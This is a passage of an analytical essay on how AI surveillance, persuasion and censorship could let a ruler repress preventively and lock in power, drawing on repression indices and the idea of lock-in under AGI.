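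Or AI might protect him by preventing opposition. Systems that read every message could detect a plan for a protest, warn the organisers, and block their money and travel before anyone else heard of it. Arrests might fall to zero. In the threshold rule, the risk under repression (p1) would be zero, but the risk without it (p0) might still be high. The ruler would be secure because of the repression and would lose that security if he gave it up.

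Watching people counts as repression here only if it involves a threat or a punishment. But people who know that a machine will detect and stop them are under threat even if it never has to act. This is the most complete form of preventive repression. The index that Titova and colleagues propose treats silence as a sign of repression, so a country where nobody could organise would score 1, the worst possible result. That assumption is doubtful, but it would matter little in this case because the surveillance system's records would show whether people had tried to organise.

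A ruler could also change what people want. An AI system that talked to everyone every day might persuade them to admire him, leaving him no opponents to threaten. This would be propaganda rather than repression if people could refuse to listen and read his critics instead, but if he kept other views from them it would be censorship, however contented they were. Davenport's warning about confusing replacement with reduction applies in both cases, because the ruler would control people's political behaviour as firmly as before.

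Less surveillance might be enough to keep a regime secure. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle in space. A regime that enforced only these limits could leave speech, religion and ordinary politics alone. The ban on rivals would put these freedoms at risk, because a ruler could easily decide that a popular party or church was becoming one. No court or colleague could overrule him, so his subjects would have to learn what he allowed by testing the limits, and they could not be sure that the limits would stay the same.
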